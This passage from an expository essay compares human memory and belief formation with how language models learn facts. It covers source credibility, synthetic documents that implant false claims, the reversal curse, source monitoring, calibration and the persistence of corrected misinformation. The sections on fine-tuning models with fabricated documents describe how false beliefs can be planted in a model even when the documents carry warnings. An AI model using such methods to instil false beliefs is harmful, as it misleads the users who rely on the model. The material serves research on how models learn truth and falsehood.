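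The first three versions produced about the same level of belief. The version in everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, especially one that described the false fact in highly technical terms. The reason is unclear because this revision changed more of the text and often made it more generic. The technical wording may have carried authority, or it may simply have resembled the test's wording.

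Other features mattered more. The experimenters started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly helped a great deal, while making the documents look more realistic helped much less. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description could answer direct questions about the fact, but it needed more varied documents to use the fact in other tasks.

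Differences between the experiments may explain why these findings don't match those on implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on data about 1,000 people for whom one tag was right and another 1,000 for whom the other tag was wrong, which gave clear evidence that the tags differed in reliability. In the credibility experiment, the fine-tuning data didn't show that any institution was more accurate than another. The models could rely only on what they had learned in pretraining, where a famous institution's name appears in true statements, false ones and jokes.

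The amount of training may also have hidden a small effect, because 40,000 documents supporting the same claim may have led the models to treat it as true whatever the source. A difference between sources would be easier to see with fewer documents, or with two sources that made conflicting claims. A source's apparent credibility made no clear difference in this setting, but it might in others.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models reading conflicting documents prefer government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media. An inability to recognise credible sources is therefore unlikely to be the explanation.

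Some evidence suggests that models do favour certain kinds of text during training. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on conflicting information. The models learned faster from formal text with fewer spelling mistakes and favoured its claims, and this preference was stronger in larger models. The researchers could create or remove such preferences by changing how often text with a given feature agreed with most of the data. A model may therefore learn to favour formal writing because formal pages have tended to agree with other pages. Such a preference would help the model learn from the correct worksheet, but it would also make the model more likely to pick up the error from the polished one that names Sydney as Australia's capital.

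### Documents labelled as false

If training took account of how trustworthy a document was, an explicit warning should have a large effect. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested this with six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that described each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after the text explaining that it was fabricated.

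Before training, a large open model called Qwen3.5 gave answers consistent with the claims 2.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 88.6 per cent after fine-tuning on the documents with warnings, and to 92.4 per cent after fine-tuning on them without warnings. Adding warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When the model instead had the documents with warnings in its context, it gave such answers 15.3 per cent of the time, so it could understand the warnings.

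The models were less likely to believe a false claim when the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". For the two claims tested this way, the rates of belief in the false version were 0 and 7 per cent. A sentence such as "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is Sydney" should therefore be less likely to teach a model the error than a page that calls Sydney the capital throughout and carries a warning at the top.

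Mayne and colleagues also examined why training leads to belief. They fine-tuned a smaller model on documents with warnings and, at the same time, on answers that denied the claim. The model learned to deny the claim and still predicted the documents as well as a model trained without these answers. When they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, belief quickly rose again. Storing the claim as true or as false fitted the text equally well, so prediction alone did not favour disbelief, and ordinary training led the model towards belief.

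They conclude that if pretraining teaches models to distrust some sources, this distrust must be weak or fairly narrow. They also tried to teach a model what such warnings mean by training it on examples for other claims, with mixed or negative results. The trial was small, though, and pretraining with many more examples could work better. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim also differs from pretraining, where pages that contradict a false claim are mixed in with those that repeat it.

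### When the wrong answers agree

Even without information about sources, a model might favour the truth because true statements agree with one another while mistakes vary. Krestnikov (2026), in the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

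In one version of the training text, the errors were random, so the model could not predict which mistake a solution would contain. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed one false rule, which made them coherent. Both versions contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, written in the same format. A model that merely reproduced these proportions would therefore give correct and incorrect solutions half the probability each.

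Krestnikov argues that earlier experiments often used a misleading measure. Suppose half of all pages name Canberra as Australia's capital, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong cities. A model that copies these proportions gives Canberra a probability of 50 per cent and each of the other cities 5 per cent. Canberra easily beats Sydney in a direct comparison, although the model has no preference for the truth. To avoid this problem, Krestnikov compares the correct answer with all the wrong answers that his procedure could have produced:

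share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σᵢ *P*(falseᵢ))

In the example, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 per cent, which is what a model without a preference should score. The table shows results for four model sizes. The middle column gives the older measure, the percentage of direct comparisons in which the model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution than to the wrong one.

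| Weights | Correct share, random errors | Direct comparisons won, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct answer 59.0 per cent of the probability, a real but modest preference. The direct comparison made that preference look about four times as large. The low shares for smaller models do not mean that they preferred false answers, because these models also gave some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, even when all their training solutions were correct.

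With a coherent false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. The shares are slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share for the largest model was 49.3 per cent. He also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models did not favour the originals over the altered versions.

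The models favored the coherent error when it was more common than the truth. They did so in 72 per cent of comparisons when the false rule appeared in 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when it appeared in 80 per cent. Random errors had less influence. When each correct solution competed with four different random errors, a model with 86 million weights was correct 36.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent that copying the proportions would give.

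### What Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper claimed that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, since one correct rule takes less information to store than a collection of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim that this preference grows with the complexity of the false system. In one experiment, moving from one false rule to two had raised the share of direct comparisons that the correct solution won from 47 to 79 per cent. On the new measure, the correct solution's share hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. It had won more direct comparisons only because the models divided the same probability among more wrong answers.

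In another experiment, Krestnikov varied how many numbers the model had to store to apply a false rule, from 1 to 64. The correct answer seemed to gain an advantage as the rule became more complicated, but again only when he ignored the other possible wrong answers. Compression remains in the paper's title, but he now treats it as the motivation for the work, not as a confirmed explanation. He also withdrew the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth and that the preference for truth appears in models of every size.

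The experiment with stored numbers produced an exception to the main finding about coherent errors. The correct answer was more probable than the one given by the simplest false rule, with 55.6 per cent of the probability in the largest model. The false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. Krestnikov does not know why this rule had a different result, so coherence alone may not determine whether an error survives.

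In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, Krestnikov instead varied whether the model could predict which mistake would appear. The correct share was about 55 per cent when the mistakes were random, and about 44 per cent when a digit in the problem determined which mistake the solution contained. In the second case, the correct answer was still more probable than the particular mistake used in training. The lower share might also reflect less certainty about the right answer rather than a preference for the false system. These models are small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

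Training can do little to filter out a factual misconception that many people share and describe consistently. If the pages that get Australia's capital wrong named many different cities, a model could give the right answer most of the time just by matching how often each city is named. But people who get it wrong usually say Sydney, and may add other details that fit, such as that Parliament meets there.

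### Source, plausibility and consistency

Implicit meta-learning most resembles checking the source of a claim. Like the children in Koenig, Clément and Harris's experiment, Pythia applied a source's record to new claims that it could not check. But the children's preference depended on remembering which adult had been right, and the probe found no sign that Pythia recalled a definition's tag. People can also trust a source less after learning that it has a motive to mislead. These experiments did not test whether a model given the same information would learn less from that source.

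The results from synthetic documents are closer to validation, because implausible facts are harder to implant in a model, just as people are less likely to accept them. But a person can reject an implausible claim the first time she hears it and remember that she rejected it. In fine-tuning, each document still makes the claim more probable, so prior knowledge delays acceptance or makes it less stable. This is somewhat like the illusory truth effect in people, though repetition usually influences them much less.

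Krestnikov's results resemble a consistency check, like a detective doubting witnesses whose stories disagree. But a detective notices the disagreement and can look for its cause, while scattered errors were only harder for the models to predict. People are not always better at resisting a consistent falsehood, as Pantazi and colleagues found with their crime reports.

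## Retrieving a fact, checking it and knowing where it came from

A stored fact is useful only if a person or language model can recall it when asked the right question. Both can recognise many facts that they fail to recall, and both usually lose track of where they learned a fact. Their errors have partly different causes. A person can sometimes remember the lesson in which she learned something, but a model has no record of which training document a fact came from unless developers train it to keep one.

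### How people find a fact again

In 1966 Tulving and Zena Pearlstone gave school pupils lists of words from categories such as animals. Pupils who saw the category names during the test recalled many more words than those who did not. When the second group then saw the names, they recalled words they had missed a few minutes earlier. Tulving and Pearlstone described such words as available in memory but not accessible. A cue works best if it was part of the original experience, so a picture of the classroom map may bring back "Canberra" when the question alone does not.

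Recognition is usually easier than recall, because the test supplies the answer and the person only has to judge it. Huang and Shanks (2021) explain in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* that people may recollect the occasion on which they encountered something, or just find it familiar. Someone who sees her butcher on a bus may be certain she knows him but not remember where from. Psychologists disagree about whether recollection and familiarity are separate processes or stronger and weaker signals from the same memory. In some theories, a person compares a cue with everything in memory at once, and the sum of the similarities determines how familiar the cue feels. A language model's feed-forward layers also match an input against many stored keys and add up the results, but they use the sum to help predict a token.

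People also reconstruct what they recall. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold a Native American folk tale. They turned canoes into boats, left out or explained away the ghosts, and filled gaps with what they knew from more familiar stories. Jon did something similar when he said he had taken the lift, going by what he always did.

Recalling something also changes the memory. In an experiment that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students read short passages and then either reread them or wrote down what they could recall. Five minutes later, those who had reread the passages remembered slightly more. After a week, they remembered 42 per cent of the ideas, while those who had practised recall remembered 56 per cent. Practising recall can also strengthen errors if nobody corrects them.

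Answering a question does not change a model's frozen weights. Developers could train the model on its own answers, which would presumably strengthen its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### Remembering a word that was not on the list

In 1995 Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a method that James Deese had used in the 1950s. Students heard lists of words, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", that were all related to a missing word, in this case "sleep". In the first experiment, students recalled the missing word for 40 per cent of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. In the second, which used longer lists, they recalled it for 55 per cent. Many said they remembered hearing the missing word.

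The usual explanation is that each word on the list brings related words to mind, so the students are likely to think of "sleep" several times. In this account, they must then decide whether they heard the word or only thought of it, and they often get its source wrong.

True memories tend to come with more detail than false ones. In *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time*, Gamoran, Raz Groman and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to learn lists of 16 words. Participants recalled one list after a minute and a half and another after a day, and explained why they thought each word had been on the list. Words with a specific reason, such as having made up a story about a pearl necklace, were correct 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for words without one. However, the reasons were less reliable after a day, when people were right about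 82 per cent of the words for which they gave a reason, compared with 99 per cent at the short delay.

### How a question brings out a fact in a model

In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues traced how language models recall facts. When a model processes a question about the capital of Australia, its early layers add many attributes of the subject, Australia, to the internal state at the position of that name. These might include Canberra, Sydney and the Australian dollar. The subject is one cue for recall, and the relation, "capital", is the other. Attention heads in later layers extract the attribute that fits the relation and carry it to the final position, where the model predicts the next token.

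These cues may work in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent of the time when they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child.

The reversal curse follows from how models are trained. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from text that contains A, but does not directly train it to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified model. If the training text states facts in only one direction, the model gives the right answer to a reversed question exactly the same score as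 the wrong ones, because the block of weights that would hold the reversed facts stays at zero.

People have less trouble with this. After learning pairs of words, they can usually recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first, although most find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards.

Researchers have since reduced the problem by training models to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such methods on four tests. A model could answer reversed questions only if its training had required it to predict the first name as well as the second. Even then, it seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Training on sentences in both orders can therefore remove the reversal curse, but adding more sentences in the same order would not. This makes the curse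 a weak candidate for a difference in kind between people and models, especially as many well-known facts appear on the web in both orders.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google researchers Calderon and Yona (2026) draw a distinction similar to Tulving and Pearlstone's, asking whether a model gives a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it could not recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each.

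To find out whether a model had encoded a fact, researchers gave it text like the passage where the fact originally appeared and checked whether it could supply the missing part. They also asked direct and reversed questions in different wordings, which the models answered with and without "thinking", or writing out intermediate steps before the answer. The researchers then assigned each fact to one of five profiles.

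| Profile | Can the model complete the original passage? | Can it answer questions about the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking, by combining other facts or guessing |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 or 12 per cent. They encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but were much worse at recalling them.

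In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with 5 to 15 per cent of those they had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems to help mainly by improving the model's access to what it has stored. A person who cannot remember a name may do something similar by running through the alphabet or picturing where she heard it.

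The test for encoding is lenient, however. The surrounding passage may help a model guess the fact, and a model that has memorised a passage may still be unable to use the fact elsewhere, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies. The models may therefore have stored fewer than 95 per cent of the facts in a usable form.

Calderon and Yona also argue that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. Reversed questions were harder for models when they had to produce the answer, but no harder when they could choose it from a list. Choosing correctly does not show that a model had stored the reversed fact, because it can work from the options. If "Tom Cruise" is an option in a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model can start from his name and use what it knows about his mother. The result is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models store the two directions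 separately.

### Why models check facts better than they produce them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how recall and recognition develop during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten wordings of each. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At one stage they were well above chance at judging whether a proposed answer was correct, but almost never gave the correct answer themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

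Verifying an answer is probably easier than producing one because the question contains the proposed answer, which acts as a cue, and the model only has to choose between "yes" and "no". To produce a name, it may have to choose several tokens in a row from its whole vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues compare this difference to the one between recognition and recall in people.

In their example, Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a professional basketball game from 2013, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 gives the correct score half the time when asked about games from that period. It accepts a correct score 80 per cent of the time and rejects an incorrect one 88 per cent of the time. If these judgements are independent, the chance that it accepts only Alice's score is 0.80 × 0.88, or 70 per cent, and the chance that it accepts only Bob's is 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4 per cent. It would accept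 both scores about 10 per cent of the time and neither about 18 per cent.

A model can also accept two incompatible answers after further training. When researchers replaced the answer to a question about an invented fact and continued training, the models produced only the new answer but confirmed both answers as correct. This suggests that models may confirm a claim partly because it is familiar, as people do when repetition makes a statement seem true.

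More reasoning did not noticeably help GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 produce facts in these tests, although thinking had helped models recall facts from Wikipedia. One possible reason is that a basketball score or a share price has few related facts that could serve as cues. The comparisons also differed, since Davidson and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, while Calderon and Yona compared thinking with no thinking.

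### False memories and hallucinations

People say that a model hallucinates when it states something false fluently and with apparent confidence. The result can resemble a false memory, but it has several possible causes. The model may never have stored the fact, in which case its calculation still makes some answer the most probable. It may have stored the fact but produced a related one, like the small models in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments that gave another attribute of the right subject. It may also have learned a false claim from its training text, or misused a document in its context. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) distinguishes misuse of the context from errors in stored knowledge, because developers need to know which one caused a mistake in order to fix it.

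People make some of these mistakes too. A pupil may say "Sydney" because the name comes to mind more easily than "Canberra", or because somebody told her it was the capital. She can make either mistake without falsely remembering an event.

The students in Roediger and McDermott's experiments made a different kind of mistake. They had probably thought of "sleep", and they wrongly attributed the thought to the voice reading the list. A model that invents a date of birth has not confused a thought with something it heard, because it has no memory of the events of its training. The closest human comparison may be confabulation, in which people, often after brain damage, give false accounts without meaning to deceive. That comparison is loose, though, because Huang and Shanks list confabulation among failures of source memory. In a conversation, a model could make a mistake more like the students'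 by attributing its own words to the user.

### How people work out where a memory came from

In 1993, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out a framework for source monitoring, which means working out where a memory came from when recalling it. They argued that memories seldom have a label that names their source, so people usually infer it from the qualities of the memory. Memories of things people perceived tend to include more detail about sensations, time and place than memories of things they imagined, which tend to include more traces of the thinking that produced them. A pupil who remembers her teacher's voice when she thinks of "Canberra" will probably conclude that she heard the name in class.

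These inferences can go wrong. Huang and Shanks describe an experiment in which people saw some words and heard others, then tried to identify words that flashed up briefly. They were more likely to say they had seen a word earlier if they could identify it, even if they had only heard it or it had not appeared at all. They apparently took the ease of reading a word as a sign that they had read it before.

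People may also guess a claim's source from its content. In *Source memory for advertisements*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020) showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands, each labelled as coming from an advertisement or an independent product-testing institute. The students rated how credible each statement was, spent about ten minutes memorising digits, and then took an unexpected memory test.

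To separate memory from guessing, the researchers used a simple model. Let *d* be the probability that a student remembers the label of an advertisement she recognises, and *a* the probability that she guesses "advertisement" when she does not remember. Then

*P*(correctly answers "advertisement") = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*

The probability of remembering the label, *d*, was 0.02 for implausible statements from advertisements and highest, at 0.37, for plausible statements from the testing institute. When students could not remember the label, they were more likely to attribute implausible statements to advertisements, although the experimenters had assigned the labels at random. If they guessed "advertisement" for such statements 60 per cent of the time, they would be correct for 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.60, or 61 per cent, of the implausible statements from advertisements while remembering almost none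 of the labels.

### What people lose when they forget the source

Forgetting a source matters because people may have had good reason to distrust it. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and attributed them to trustworthy or untrustworthy authors. At first, the articles attributed to trustworthy authors changed more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and the usual explanation is that people remember the message but no longer connect it with its source. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back, so they had not completely forgotten it.

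"Sleeper effect" can also refer to the stronger claim that a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time. This increase has been harder to reproduce. Later work suggests that it depends on conditions such as whether people learn that the source is unreliable only after they have taken in the message.

Bell and colleagues found only the weaker effect. On a scale from −3 to 3, students at first gave plausible statements from the institute an average rating of 1.37, and those from advertisements 0.66. In the later test, the averages were 0.91 and 0.64. The gap shrank by more than half because statements from the institute lost credibility, while those from advertisements did not gain any.

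In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a source's tag seemed to affect the model while it was learning, not when it answered. Such an effect would not disappear just because the model could no longer identify the source. People who forget a source can lose their reason for doubting a claim, unless their doubts also affected how they took it in.

### Which document taught the model a fact

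The question of which training document a model learned a fact from is easy to confuse with the question of where it got an answer in the current conversation. That answer might come from a document, the user or the model's own weights.

Ordinary pretraining does not teach a model to connect a fact with the document that stated it. A fact such as Australia's capital has no single source anyway, because many pages mention it. If a user asks where the model learned it, the model can produce a plausible citation, much as Bell's students guessed that implausible claims came from advertisements.

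In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to identify its sources. They generated 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

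The model answered 88.8 per cent of these questions correctly. When its answer was correct, its first choice of document was also correct 47.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 39.8 per cent when the identifiers were random numbers, which contain no clue to the names of the people in a document. The model had therefore learned to do more than guess the source from a surname.

The method worked when the identifier appeared after every sentence. It worked poorly when the identifier appeared only at the beginning of a document. Putting it only at the end also worked poorly, unless the experimenters taught the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. The training text also had to include copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Each fact came from only one document, so the experiment does not show how the model would deal with a fact that appears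 on thousands of pages.

Even so, the results show that a model's weights can connect a fact with its source, so ordinary models lack this connection partly because of how developers train them. The connection is more like a pupil's rote memory of "Canberra, page 12" than an episodic memory of the afternoon when she read that page. Like ordinary models, most adults cannot say where they learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, but they can sometimes remember the source of a fact without having tried to memorize it.

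### Where an answer in a conversation came from

A conversation shows who wrote each part of it, so a model should find it easier to identify sources there. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Reality monitoring is the ability to distinguish what one perceived from what one imagined. Six open models received word pairs, some of which were missing the second word. The models copied the second word if it was there and made one up if it wasn't. They then had to say whether the word had come from the user or from themselves.

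When asked immediately where a word had come from, all six models identified every word they had made up. They were less consistent with the user's words, partly because some models copied them incorrectly. In a second experiment, the models worked through a set of word pairs before answering questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of the user's words but only 38 per cent of their own.

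Ranjan and colleagues interpret this through the source monitoring framework, in which memories of things people perceived have more detail. But the models may just have tended to answer that words came from the user. The measure *d*′ shows how well a model can distinguish two sources, separately from any tendency to prefer one answer. A value of zero means it can't distinguish them. Without feedback, *d*′ was close to zero for most of the models, but it was about 2 for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on the shorter sets.

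The experimenters kept the software's default limit on context length, which may also have contributed to the errors by dropping the earliest exchanges from some conversations. The six models were not among the most capable available in 2026.

The word pairs came from lists like those of Roediger and McDermott. People are more likely to form false memories of closely related words, but relatedness hardly affected the models' judgements about the words' sources. In the first experiment, the models were slightly better at copying the user's words when the words were closely related. People also tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones, so the overall bias looks similar in people and models, but its causes may be different.

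In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models report the source of their answers. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. For a question about France's capital, a model that answers "Tokyo" after reading a document that says so should name the document, while a model that answers "Paris" after reading a document about snow should name its own knowledge.

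The experimenters changed the model's cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model can reuse them when processing later tokens. When they removed or replaced the document's part of the cache after the model had answered, the model never changed its report of the source, even though it could quote the replacement. They kept only cases in which the model initially gave the expected answer and source report, so they did not measure how accurate such reports usually are.

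They then compared cases in which the model gave the same one-word answer to the same question after reading different documents. When they copied the intermediate results for the question and answer from one case into the other, the model always reported the source from the case they had copied from. The report therefore depended on information stored in those results when the model answered, and not simply on rereading the document or checking whether "Paris" agreed with the model's own knowledge.

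Brink and colleagues also found that a model's internal state contains information about whether it took an answer from its context or its weights. Simple classifiers they trained to detect this from the internal state scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while classifiers that saw only the text scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

This is the closest any of the models come to human source monitoring, since people also use traces of earlier thinking to infer where something came from. However, Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether the trace shows that the model used the document or only that a relevant one was available. The trace is also part of the conversation's temporary state, whereas a person may still remember a week later that she found a fact in an atlas.

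### Confidence, and when to look something up

People often feel that they know something before they can recall it. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they could not answer, asked whether they thought they would recognise the answer. They later chose the right answer from a list more often when they had thought they would recognise it. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill found that people with a word on the tip of their tongue could often give its first letter or number of syllables. But a feeling of knowing can come from familiarity with the question rather than memory of the answer. In experiments by Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter, people were more likely to think they knew the answer to a sum if they had already seen its numbers in a different sum.

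A model's confidence can mean either the probability it gives an answer or the level of certainty it states in words. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. A common measure of calibration error sorts *N* answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

error = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *N*) |accuracyᵍ − confidenceᵍ|

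Here *n*ᵍ is the number of answers in group *g*. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with 50 per cent confidence and gets 20 right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could learn to predict whether they would know an answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less well calibrated after the training that turned it into an assistant.

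Models can do much worse when they judge where something came from. In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test, a model's stated confidence did not predict whether it had named the right source. When the experimenters told Llama 3.3 after each answer whether it was right, it became more accurate on the shorter sets but tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. People had a similar problem with imagined words in an earlier experiment that used the same kind of material. They were as certain when they named the wrong source as when they named the right one.

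A person who knows they might be wrong has a reason to look the answer up. A model with a search tool can do the same, but it has to recognise when it needs to. Davidson and colleagues found that the smallest version of GPT 5.4 declined most requests to produce poorly documented facts but was less cautious when asked to confirm them.

Looking something up also makes its source easier to identify, because the page is available and labelled. But a model can ignore the page and answer from its weights. Brink and colleagues found that using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70 per cent, though using the right one did not guarantee a correct answer. People can also confuse what they have looked up with what they know. Matthew Fisher and colleagues reported in 2015 that people rated their own ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly after searching the internet for explanations.

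## Correction by other people, and what corresponds to it in models

Other people correct many of a person's mistakes by contradicting her, arguing with her or publishing a retraction. This usually weakens a false belief without removing it, and conversation also spreads errors. Developers and users can correct a language model too, but a correction made in conversation doesn't change the weights, and changing the weights to correct one fact often leaves related facts uncorrected. A model also keeps no record of having been wrong unless someone gives it a place to store one.

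### What remains after a retraction

In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 81 students a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Most of the students read that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some of these later read that the closet had been empty, and some also read about petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The students then answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes, and the experimenters counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas.

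| What the students read | Answers relying on paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 |
| The same, then that the closet was empty | 4.14 |
| The same, then that the closet was empty, with evidence of arson | 2.60 |
| An empty closet from the start, with evidence of arson | 2.10 |

A bare denial made almost no difference, although 95 per cent of the students who read it could recall it. Giving students an alternative cause helped much more. In another experiment, some students read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most remembered this but rarely used it to explain the fire, so reading about the materials was not enough to make students blame them. People seem to keep using a discredited cause because rejecting it would leave a gap in the story.

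Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, a name from Johnson and Seifert (1994), *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. In those experiments, a correction given immediately after the false claim worked no better than a later one. This makes it less likely that people simply fail to undo conclusions they have already drawn. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes another explanation, that people retrieve the false claim but not its correction. The students remembered the correction well when asked about corrections, which seems to count against this explanation, but it may not have come to mind when they were thinking about fumes.

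In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated one of the 1994 experiments in French with 44 people and confirmed the effect. They also describe a less favourable result from a 2019 study, *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. The comparison group in that study never read the false claim, but read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had first read the claim presented as true. Either the correction had worked fully, or mentioning the materials in a correction was enough to make people use them in their explanations.

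The average effect is much smaller than the effect in the warehouse figures. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that misinformation still had a small but statistically significant effect after it was corrected (*r* = −.05). The effect may also depend on the kind of claim. In *Did he or didn't he?*, people read an accusation against someone and then its retraction, and the accusation still affected their impression of the person in only one of three experiments.

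A recent dispute turned on how to measure success. The correction effect is the difference between people who read only the false claim and people who also read a correction. Persistence is the difference that remains between the corrected people and people who never read the claim. For the bare denial in the warehouse experiment, the correction effect is 4.32 − 4.14, or 0.18 answers, and persistence is 4.14 − 2.10, or 2.04. With the alternative cause they are 1.72 and 0.50. (The 2.10 is only a rough baseline for the bare denial, because that group had also read about arson.)

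A 2023 meta-analysis of false claims about science pooled the effects of corrections with the effects that the claims still had after correction, reversing the sign of the second group. The average was close to zero, at 0.11 standard deviations. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this had led many researchers to conclude that corrections do nothing. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never claimed this, and gave the correction effect alone as 0.39. Both sides accept that corrections help. An average near zero means that corrections remove about as much of a claim's influence as they leave, though only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects.

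### What makes a correction work

The warehouse experiment suggests that corrections work better when they replace a false claim than when they only deny it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, likewise concludes that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. A pupil who is told only that Sydney is not Australia's capital may go on reasoning as if it were. If she is told that Australia built Canberra as its capital, as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, she learns both the right answer and why the largest city is not the capital.

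The effect of a correction also depends on who makes it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse when that source was credible or had repeated the claim many times. In 2013 Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci reported that people relied less on a false claim when they trusted the person who corrected it, whereas the corrector's expertise made little difference. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, correcting a claim and discrediting its source each reduced people's reliance on the claim, and the correction had the larger effect.

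The evidence on advance warnings is mixed. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on a retracted claim if they had first read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect. *Vaccination against misinformation* also found a benefit from inoculation, which prepares people for misleading arguments before they meet them. But in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, warning people about the source beforehand did not reliably reduce their reliance on false AI-generated text, while debunking the text afterwards did.

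### Argument and reputation

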